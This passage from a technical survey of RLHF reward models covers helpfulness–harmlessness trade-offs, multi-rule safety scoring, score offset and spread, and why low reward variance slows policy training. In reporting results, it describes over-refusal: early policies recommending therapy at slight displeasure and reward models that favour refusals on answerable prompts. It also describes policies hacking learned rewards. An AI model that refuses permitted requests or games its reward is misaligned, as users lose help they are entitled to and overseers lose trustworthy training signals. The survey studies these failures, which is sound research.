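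They varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons, and trained reward models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. A model trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have consistently applied the wrong preference. For example, a model trained to prefer willing answers would also prefer them when someone asked for help with a robbery. Meta's two models stayed above 50% on each other's tests, probably because each was trained on some of both kinds of data.

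Reward models trained on a mixture could do well on both tests, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Bai and colleagues also gave the harmlessness loss ten times its normal weight, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a mixed model may first classify the prompt and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better. If so, a large reward model learns to make the distinction that Meta marked with its safety tag.

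The conflict seems unusual. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training data, large reward models lost no accuracy on summaries, helpfulness or harmlessness. So one reward model can learn several kinds of task, at least when the tasks don't require opposite judgements of similar text.

Mixing did cause mild score compression. With helpfulness data alone, the score gaps predicted the model's accuracy very closely. With mixed data, the gaps slightly understated it, so when a gap implied 73% accuracy, for example, the actual accuracy would be somewhat higher.

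A more obvious problem was that many policies early in the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

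They attribute this partly to how easy it is to refuse. A policy only has to recognise a harmful request and say "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers had continued each conversation with the more harmful response, so the later turns contained few examples of a better reply, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the person's mind. Training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The finished policies were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone.

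### Ten scores for ten safety rules

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) split safety further, into ten rules such as avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate both responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on every rule. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict all ten ratings, and combined its predictions into a weighted average.

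The weights depend on entropy, a measure of how varied a rule's ratings are across the whole dataset:

H = −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of responses that received each rating.

Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings. A rule that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives 90% of responses the same rating and divides the rest equally among the other four has an entropy of 0.46, so its weight is 1.8 times that of the first rule. Li and colleagues penalise varied ratings because, among their ten rules, those with higher entropy agreed less often with people's preferences. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other.

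This pattern may not hold for other rules. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight, even though it couldn't distinguish any pair of responses. Its weight would only shrink the differences that the other rules produce. The paper's theorem doesn't exclude this case, because it assumes that a rule with maximum entropy rates good and bad responses alike.

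The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench's safety tasks. Two tasks use prompts from XSTest. The better response is a refusal in the first and an answer in the second, so a reward model that always scored refusals higher would get 100 on the first and 0 on the second.

| Reward model | Should refuse | Should respond | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, from ordinary Llama | 99.3 | 13.6 | 66.6 |
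| Bradley–Terry, from Skywork's reward model | 100 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten rules, entropy weights | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 89.6 | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The first row shows a nearly blanket preference for refusals. But the ten-rule models started from Skywork's weights, so the second row is the fairer comparison. There, their advantage on prompts that should be answered falls from 59 points to 12. Entropy weights add only 2 points on that task. Most of their gain over equal weights comes from another task, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rises from 79.4% to 91.9%.

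The result on harmless prompts reversed when the starting reward model was FsfairX. The single-score version preferred the answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for entropy weights and 42.0% for equal weights. Entropy weights still had the best overall safety score, at 83.1%. Splitting the score into rules therefore doesn't reliably correct a preference for refusals, and the starting model can matter more.

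### Who decides how much safety counts

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several reward model designs on questions about images. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and chose how much weight each rating should have for that question. A harmless but unhelpful refusal might get −2 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Its combined score would be −2 if only helpfulness counted and 0 if the two had equal weight. These weights work like Meta's tag, but they can take intermediate values.

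All three designs used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives accuracy in percent on pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2.

| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | – | – | 79.1 |
| Two scores, then a small network to combine them | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Two scores and a combined score, trained together | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

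The middle design judges helpfulness almost as well as the last one but is 11 points worse on the combined score. Its final network receives only the two scores, so the same pair of scores always produces the same total, whatever the question. The last design uses the question to compute its combined score. Its lead over the single-score model is harder to interpret, because it also learned from the separate ratings. The same GPT-4o process labelled the test pairs and the training data, which probably favours every design that learned those ratings.

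Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained policies with separate scorers for harmful and harmless prompts. A moderation tool that detects harmful content scored responses to harmful prompts, and a general reward model scored responses to harmless ones. This balanced safety and unnecessary refusals better than using the general reward model for everything. The comparison changes both the number of scorers and the source of the safety score, so it doesn't show which change helped.

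Their safety score also removes small differences by design. Any response that the moderation tool rates below 0.1 for every kind of harm gets the full score of 1. Both paracetamol answers would presumably score 1, and if all eight responses in a GRPO group did, every advantage would be zero. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the scores soon stopped improving, the responses became much shorter, and the policy began refusing harmless requests.

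### Two scores on one scale

Separate reward models can differ in size as well as in training data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) pairs a 70-billion-parameter helpfulness model with an 8-billion-parameter safety model. Because the two are trained separately, their scores are not necessarily on the same scale.

The simplest solution is never to compare scores from different reward models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model is used. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and the safety model on single responses labelled safe or unsafe. Their scores mean different things, but the same model scores every response to a given prompt. RLOO and GRPO therefore cancel any difference in level between the two models' scores, and GRPO also cancels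 any difference in spread. Meta's rule lacked this protection because its threshold could cause different reward models to score two responses to the same prompt.

The drawback of choosing one score per prompt is that the safety score alone doesn't reward the policy for making a safe response useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) scores each response to a safety-related prompt for both safety and helpfulness. A response with unsafe content gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful response gets little. Offering a safe alternative counts as helpful, so the car dealer's best reply might suggest how to sell faulty cars honestly, for parts, which would score higher than a bare refusal.

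Another option is Safe RLHF, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes as using one model to measure helpfulness and a second to measure harm. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. Developers have to set that limit, but they don't have to decide how many points of helpfulness make up for one point of harm. The original method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained policy will stay within the limit.

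## How widely the scores are spread on different sets of prompts

A single reward model can score responses to one set of prompts far higher than responses to another. Part of the variation in scores is prompt offset, the difference in average score between prompts, which RLOO and GRPO cancel. Another part is score spread, how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt, which the policy learns from.

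A histogram of all the scores mixes the spread within each problem with the differences between problems. Suppose three answers to one problem score 20, 21 and 22, and three answers to another score 28, 29 and 30. The standard deviation of all six scores is 4.1, but within each problem it is only 0.8.

### Safety, maths and general prompts

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) plots the scores for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the maths problems in GSM8K and the general requests in UltraFeedback. For UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the responses and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them. The experiments on the other two datasets followed "the same setup", so the same two models probably wrote and scored the responses for all three, though Pukdee and colleagues don't say so explicitly.

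The text gives numbers only for GSM8K, where most generated responses score around 25. The plots combine offset and spread, so a wider distribution for one dataset would not show that a policy learns more from its prompts.

To build test pairs from GSM8K, Pukdee and colleagues sampled several responses to each problem and checked the final number in each. They paired a random correct response with the highest-scoring wrong one. The reward model scored some correct responses below wrong responses to the same problem, so they kept a pair only if the correct response scored at least 2 points higher.

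After the filter removes the misranked pairs, the correct responses average about 25 and the wrong ones about 15, but the two distributions overlap heavily. Because the correct response scores higher in every remaining pair, the overlap must come from differences between problems. For example, a wrong answer to one problem might score 22 and a correct answer to another only 18. Unlike the misranked pairs, this overlap does not harm training with RLOO or GRPO.

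The average lead of 10 points is a poor estimate of how widely scores spread during training. The filter raised the average lead by removing close and misranked pairs, while choosing the highest-scoring wrong response lowered it. Most of Llama's responses score about as high as the correct responses in the test, so a typical group may contain few responses that score near 15.

### When gaps depend on what the generator writes

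Pukdee and colleagues also work out what a new reward model learns from preference data of this kind. In their simplest case, each training pair consists of the best of N responses and another response drawn separately. If every individual response is rare, their result reduces to

score gap between A and B = (N − 1) × ln(F(A) / F(B)),

where F is the share of the generator's responses that are no better than the given one. Suppose N is 4, A is at the 90th percentile and B at the 45th. The reward model learns a gap of 2.1 points. If the generator rarely writes anything between A and B in quality, B might be at the 80th percentile, and the gap shrinks to 0.35. A and B could be exactly the same texts in both cases. A reward model could therefore learn narrow gaps on one type of prompt because of the responses in its training data, even if the real differences in quality are large.

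To test this, they changed how often responses from certain parts of the score range appeared in the training data. They trained reward models on 512 pairs at a time, repeated each test with ten random seeds, and measured accuracy.

| Dataset | Raised accuracy | Lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses, or fewer low-scoring ones |
| GSM8K | Fewer middle-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
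| UltraFeedback | Fewer middle- to high-scoring responses | More middle- to high-scoring responses |

Adding high-scoring responses worsened results on all three datasets, which fits the formula. A generator that writes mostly excellent responses produces few examples of the mistakes the reward model has to recognise.

### Three prompt sets at Amazon

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model from the open GLM-4.5-Air-Base. The model went through supervised fine-tuning and then seven stages of reinforcement learning. The maths and coding stages came first because their automatic checks are the hardest rewards to exploit. RLHF came last, to limit how long the policy could exploit a learned reward model.

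The team considered three sources of prompts for RLHF. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Arena Human Preference comes from votes on chatbot responses, and HelpSteer3 contains varied and often complex instructions. Before training, they scored the existing responses in all three with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The last column below is the average score of the chosen responses minus the average score of the rejected ones.

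| Prompt set | Pairs | Chosen, average score | Rejected, average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The sets differ far more in how high their responses score than in the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Even the rejected Arena responses score higher on average than the chosen HelpSteer3 responses. The midpoint between chosen and rejected scores is 21 points lower for HH-RLHF than for Arena, while the largest and smallest gaps differ by only 2.5 points.

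Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the sets by these scores, because Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero. The difference in score level also reflects the responses, not only the prompts. Chosen responses average 1,055 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Arena and 79 in HH-RLHF, and the two sets' responses came from different models.

The average gap also depends on both how far apart the scores are and how often the reward model agrees with the labels. If the two responses always scored 8 points apart, agreeing with 76% of the labels would give an average gap of 0.76 × 8 − 0.24 × 8 = 4.2, and agreeing with 92% would give 6.7. The difference between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 could therefore arise even if the scores were equally spread on both.

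### What happened when the team trained on them

HelpSteer3 had the widest gap but worked badly in training. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues found that the reward model had difficulty consistently scoring the policy's responses to HelpSteer3's complex instructions. The gap in the table was measured on existing responses, but training used only the prompts, and the policy wrote new responses. A wide gap between existing responses is therefore weak evidence of a good learning signal.

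Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The team then dropped every example with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate response, about a third of the original 112,052, and trained the final model on the rest. During that run, the model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 80.0 to 80.7, and none of the monitored benchmarks moved by more than 1.3 points. The effect on coding is harder to judge because the model's LiveCodeBench scores, 75.9 after its coding stage and 76.4 at the end, were measured five more stages apart.

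Training on the filtered prompts also improved the policy. Its win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The prompts were evidently still useful, even though HH-RLHF's recorded responses had negative scores.

Prompt offset could still affect this run through the length penalty, which was applied before GRPO could cancel the offset. The penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses only if those scores were positive. If two overlong responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, both lose points. With an offset of −5, the same responses score −2 and −4, and neither loses points.

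Chang and colleagues measured spread within single prompts at an earlier stage, which trained the model to search the web. The policy attempted each question eight times, and a language model judged the answers. All eight attempts failed on 15.5% of the questions and all eight succeeded on 31.4%, so nearly half the questions had no spread. The team kept only questions with one to three successes.

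Most such groups contain only a few successes, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can exaggerate small gaps. If one response in a group of 16 beats the rest, which all have the same score, its advantage is 3.75 whether it leads by a full point or by a tenth of a point in partial credit. The judge sometimes gave the same answer different marks, so a small lead could be noise. In a paired test, the run without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every check, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

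### How much of the variation lies between prompts

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separate offset from spread directly by estimating what share of the variance in scores lies between prompts. A share of 0 would mean that knowing the prompt does not help predict how high a response will score. A share of 1 would mean that all responses to the same prompt get the same score.

| Dataset | Reward models and judges | Human ratings |
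|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six reward models) | −0.01 |
| HelpSteer | 0.45 to 0.65 (eighteen scorers) | 0.26 |

An estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance. The standard deviation between prompts is 1.3 times the standard deviation within them when the share is 0.64, and 0.7 times when the share is 0.34.

On HelpSteer2, people's average ratings were about the same from prompt to prompt, but the reward models' average scores differed widely. On HelpSteer, the human ratings also varied by prompt. Each response there had only one rater, and random rating errors lower the measured share of variation that lies between prompts. Correcting for these errors raises the share to between 0.32 and 0.42, which is still lower than any scorer's.

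Some of the offset comes from the responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same general instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. But a prompt's average score no longer tracked quality. Its correlation with the average human rating on HelpSteer fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

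The offset is therefore useful for selecting responses from many prompts at once. The 30% of HelpSteer responses that each of the six reward models scored highest had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score before selecting responses lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33.

These shares can't show whether the spread is too small, because a share of 0.64 could result from compressed scores within prompts or from unusually large offsets. The results also don't separate reasoning prompts from creative or safety prompts.

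### Replacing scores with ranks

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses to each of 10 helpfulness prompts, using PaLM 2, a Google model several generations old. They scored the responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and, for each prompt, plotted the scores against their rank. Evenly spaced scores would have formed a straight line. On most prompts the points clearly deviated from one, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt.

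Uneven scores aren't necessarily wrong, although Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration. If 90 responses are about equally good and 10 are terrible, a good reward model should score the 90 close together and the 10 far below them. The plot shows that score distributions vary even within one type of prompt, but it doesn't show which of them are faulty.

Their remedy replaces each score with the share of the starting policy's responses that the response beats, counting a tie as half a win:

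rank score = (responses beaten + ½ × ties) / number of starting responses.

The rank scores were computed from 100 starting responses per prompt. They preserve the order of the original scores but remove the offset and any stretching or squeezing. If ties are rare, the starting policy's rank scores average 0.5 on every prompt, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. A maths prompt with widely spread scores and a poetry prompt with compressed ones would therefore begin training with about the same average and spread.

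But converting scores to ranks discards the distances between the scores. Suppose the starting policy writes the four answers to the rainbow question equally often, and the reward model scores them as Model X did. The table gives the RLOO advantages with and without ranks.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Advantage from scores | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.50 | −2.30 |
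| Rank score | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Advantage from rank scores | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |

With ranks, training discourages "violet" even though it is correct, because the small gap between violet and green counts as much as the large gap between violet and brown. GRPO also equalises the spread across prompts, but it keeps the relative distances between scores, so "violet" would still get a positive advantage of 0.37.

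Ranks also bunch together once the policy has improved enough to beat nearly all 100 starting responses. Its scores are then just below 1, and its best responses score barely higher than its good ones.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries. For the same KL divergence, their policies beat the starting policy more often than competing methods' policies did on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as often on summaries. Their results were similar to GRPO's. A larger PaLM 2 model judged which responses won, and it agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so their results can't be used to compare one model's spread of scores on the two.

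### The measurement that is missing

No published study appears to report how widely one reward model's scores spread within each prompt for reasoning, factual, creative and safety tasks together. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) comes close, plotting score distributions for individual prompts from a general instruction set, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using four language models and three reward models. Most distributions were smooth with a few peaks, and some were lopsided. With Qwen2.5-7B and the reward model ArmoRM, most had a long tail of low scores.

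The shape of the score distribution affects what a policy learns. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 have the same standard deviation as scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1, but the first set mainly trains the policy to avoid one bad response, while the second trains it to repeat one good response.

*Fixing It in Post* (2025) breaks scores down by type of task, but it compares samples in training datasets instead of several responses to one prompt, so it doesn't measure spread within a prompt. In one analysis, requests for information made up about 35% of the samples with the top score, creative writing about 15%, and maths between 2% and 8%. Those shares depend on how many samples of each type the dataset contains.

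A researcher could fill the gap by using one policy to write responses and one reward model to score them. The policy would write 32 responses to each of 250 prompts per type, 32,000 in all, with the same sampling settings. The researcher would calculate the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, then combine the results for each type by taking the square root of the average of their squares. *GoLongRL* (2026) uses this statistic to bring rewards from different tasks closer to a common scale. With 32 responses, the standard deviation for a single prompt would typically be off by about 13%, but these errors would largely average out over 250 prompts. The researcher would need to measure the offset separately, for example with the standard deviation of the prompts' average scores.

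That would show where the scores bunch together, but finding compression also requires measuring how much the responses really differ. The vote splits suggested earlier for stories could be used for all four types of prompt. If 80% of people prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of 1.39 points, so a reward model that gives a gap of 0.4 has compressed the difference by a factor of 3.5. This matters if the factor is much larger for some types of prompt than for others. The method would not work for pairs on which everyone agrees, because the implied gap has no upper limit. For those pairs, the researcher could check how often the reward model gets the order right, using verifiers on reasoning prompts and fact-checkers on factual ones.

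Some of the spread would be noise. The researcher could estimate how much by rewording each prompt without changing its meaning and scoring the same responses again. Any shift shared by all the responses to the same prompt would be a change in offset, and the remaining changes would be noise in the spread.

Comparing two reward models would require first putting their scores on the same scale because, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, multiplying every score by c multiplies the reward variance by c². The rescaling has to use one factor for all four types of prompt, since a separate factor for each would erase the differences the study is meant to find.

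## Why a small spread of scores slows training

A policy learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, even if the scores rank those responses perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (NeurIPS 2025) and test it by training small language models.

They measure the spread by reward variance. For one prompt,

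reward variance = average of (score − mean score)².

Reward variance is the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score, taken over all the responses the policy could write and weighted by how often it writes them. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy. If a policy writes four responses equally often and they score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the reward variance is 1.25. If the scores were a tenth as far apart, it would be 0.0125.

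### From a small variance to a small gradient

The gradient is the change in the policy's parameters that raises the average score fastest. For one prompt,

gradient = average of (score − mean score) × (direction that makes the response more probable).

Probabilities add up to one, so the policy can't make every response more probable at once. The gradient therefore depends on how far each response's score is from the mean score, and it is small if every likely response scores close to that mean.

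Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, A and B. It writes A with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is its only parameter, and A scores g points higher than B. The reward variance is then p(1 − p)g², and the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p)g.

| Case | Score gap g | Probability of A | Reward variance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Compressed gap | 0.1 | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
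| Better response is rare | 1 | 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

In the last row, the reward model separates the two responses clearly, but the policy rarely generates the better one, so nearly all its responses get the same score. Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

For a real language model, Razin and colleagues extend a result from *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) and show that

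size of gradient ≤ constant × L × J × variance^(1/3).

L is the maximum length of a response, and J measures how much the model's outputs change when its parameters change. The proof divides responses into those that score within some distance c of the mean and those that score further away. The first group adds little to the gradient because its scores deviate by at most c. The second adds little because it is rare, with a total probability of at most variance / c². Making c proportional to the cube root of the variance balances the two limits.

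A shorter argument gives a tighter limit on the gradient. The average distance of scores from their mean can't exceed the standard deviation, so the limit shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation. This matches the first two rows of the table, where cutting the gap to a tenth also cuts the gradient to a tenth.

### Why the gradient stays small

A small gradient would do little harm if it soon grew, as a ball near the top of a hill speeds up once it reaches the slope. Razin and colleagues rule this out by limiting how fast the variance can rise:

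growth rate of variance ≤ 24 × L² × J² × variance^(4/3).

If the variance starts at v, it can grow to at most 8v by time 1 / (16 × L² × J² × v^(1/3)). The smaller v is, the later that time comes.

Theorem 1 converts this into a minimum training time. For the average quality of the responses to a prompt to rise by a chosen amount,

time needed ≥ C × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Quality can mean either the reward model's score or the true quality. C depends on the size of the rise, the KL coefficient, L and J. If these stay fixed, reducing the variance by a factor of 100 multiplies the minimum time by 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. For a tabular policy, a simplified model in which each response to each prompt has its own parameter, the minimum time grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the variance, so the same reduction multiplies it by 10.

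Because the theorem gives only a minimum, a large variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The minimum is also far too low to predict the length of a real run, since the formula for C divides by 8L², which is about 2.1 million for responses of 512 tokens. The theorem does establish how the minimum changes as the scores bunch together. J could in principle grow during training and offset a low variance.

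### Perfect accuracy and slow learning

Theorem 2 applies this to accuracy. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses. One reward model ranks them all correctly but gives them scores between 0 and 0.001. Another scores the best response 1 and the other 99 close to 0, in reverse order of quality. It correctly ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, those that include the best response, so its accuracy is 2%.

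As the first model's scores get closer together, the training time needed grows without limit. With the second model, the time is at most proportional to 1 / (the policy's starting probability of writing the best response), provided the KL penalty isn't too strong. A very inaccurate reward model can therefore improve a policy faster than a perfect one, as long as the policy sometimes writes the response that the inaccurate model favours.

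The proof holds for almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. This is not a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, which are usually easier to hack. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several finished responses.

By Theorem 3, which reward model is better for training depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models each score a different good response 1 and everything else −1. If a policy writes the first response 20% of the time and the second once in a million, its reward variance is 0.64 under the first model and 0.000004 under the second. The policy will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. For a policy with the two probabilities swapped, the second model is better, even if both policies start at the same average quality.

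This might explain why the reward model with the highest benchmark score in the PPO comparison by Malik and colleagues barely improved the policy.

### Seven sets of scores for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model that they had trained on 10,000 examples of following instructions. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. To avoid the cost of human judges, they treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of each response and relabelled all the preference pairs to match. They used 33,135 samples to train reward models and 8,284 to train the policy.

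The experiment compared seven reward models. Five were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and differed in the share of training pairs that consisted of the policy's own responses: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The remaining pairs used UltraFeedback's existing responses. The sixth multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which kept them perfectly accurate but lowered their variance. The seventh was ArmoRM itself.

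The team sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts. To put the scores on a common scale, they subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores and divided by the standard deviation. The total variance was therefore about 1, so reward variance is the share of the variation that lies within prompts. A low value can mean that the scores for each prompt are close together or that average scores differ widely between prompts. In the table, on-policy accuracy is measured on pairs of the policy's own responses, and off-policy accuracy is measured on pairs from UltraFeedback.

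| Source of scores | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, half the prompts compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

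The team then trained the policy with RLOO, using two responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Each response's advantage is therefore its score minus the other's. The root-mean-square gap between the two scores was 1.12 for the first reward model and 0.47 for the compressed scores. The team ran training three times for each set of scores, and each run lasted six epochs, each covering half the prompts.

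True quality rose much more slowly with the compressed scores than with less accurate reward models, including the one that ranked only 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models improved true quality faster than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM's scores defined true quality.

That advantage did not last. When training with a trained reward model continued for long enough, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to hack the reward. Policies trained on accurate scores also tended to reach a given quality with less drift from the starting policy. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but inaccurate on the policy's own responses improved the policy little and were prone to being hacked.

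The compressed scores had almost no spread on half the prompts. Since their variance averaged 0.111 overall, it must have been about 0.22 on the other half, close to ArmoRM's normal 0.256. In effect, the policy trained on ordinary ArmoRM scores for half its prompts and had almost no learning signal on the rest. The result shows how losing the signal on many prompts slows training. It is weaker evidence about mild compression applied evenly to all prompts, although Razin and colleagues report similar trends when they varied the share of prompts and the amount of compression.

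### How well variance predicts improvement

Razin and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each property of the scores and the gain in true quality after one epoch. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. Accuracy combines on-policy and off-policy pairs, and the last column averages accuracy with variance.

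| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another model's scores as true quality | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, scores scaled to equal average variance | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Variance alone was a good predictor only in the main experiment. Variance and accuracy together predicted well in four of the five experiments. In the other, the trained reward models all had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could explain little.

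These correlations are very uncertain. The published rank correlations are consistent with a sample of six, which apparently leaves out ArmoRM itself. With six points, a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

Variance and on-policy accuracy also fall together from the first to the fifth trained reward model in the main experiment, so comparing these five models can't separate their effects. The negative correlation between accuracy and improvement depends heavily on the artificially compressed scores, which combine perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues note that this correlation can change with the set of reward models.

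Variance correlated much more strongly, at 0.98, with the rise in the score used for training. This is partly an effect of scale, because the same change in the policy adds more points when scores are further apart.

### High variance with low accuracy

A second experiment used four public reward models and six policies. The table shows the gain in true quality after two epochs, with each reward model's RewardBench accuracy in brackets. The policies marked "Instruct" are Meta's instruction-tuned versions. Razin and colleagues trained the others on UltraFeedback first.

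| Policy | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

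The best reward model varied with the policy, as Theorem 3 predicts. RM-Tulu-8B produced the largest gain for Llama-3.2-1B, although its benchmark accuracy was 16 points below that of the most accurate model. Benchmark accuracy was still useful, since the most accurate model did best on four of the six policies. Some of the differences, including all those in the last row, are small enough to be due to chance.

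RM-Gemma-2B gave every policy the highest reward variance and the largest rise in the score used for training, but on four policies it produced the smallest true gain of the four reward models. It ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own response pairs correctly, so much of its wide spread reflected error. A developer who chose a reward model by variance alone would have chosen the worst one for most of these policies.

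The same reward model's variance also differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had a variance of 0.644 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.336 on its Instruct version.

### Spread also affects where training ends

With a KL penalty, a small spread limits the final result as well as the speed, because the policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β) before rescaling. For two responses A and B, this gives

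final odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(score gap / β).

With β fixed at 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, and a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by about 1.35. If the starting policy wrote only A and B, equally often, the finished policy would write A 95% of the time with the larger gap and 57% with the smaller one, and training for longer would not change either figure.

If β were lowered to 0.1, the gap of 0.3 would also multiply the odds by 20. But β normally applies to every prompt, and on a prompt with a gap of 3 the multiplier would become e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The penalty would then barely keep the policy from exploiting errors in the scores on that prompt.

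The Pythia experiment used a low coefficient, 0.05, so even moderate gaps between scores could have a large effect. But on the half of the prompts with compressed scores, the typical gap was only about 0.0007, which changes the odds by about 1%. Training on those prompts could therefore change the policy almost not at all, however long it ran.

### Later evidence for and against a wide spread

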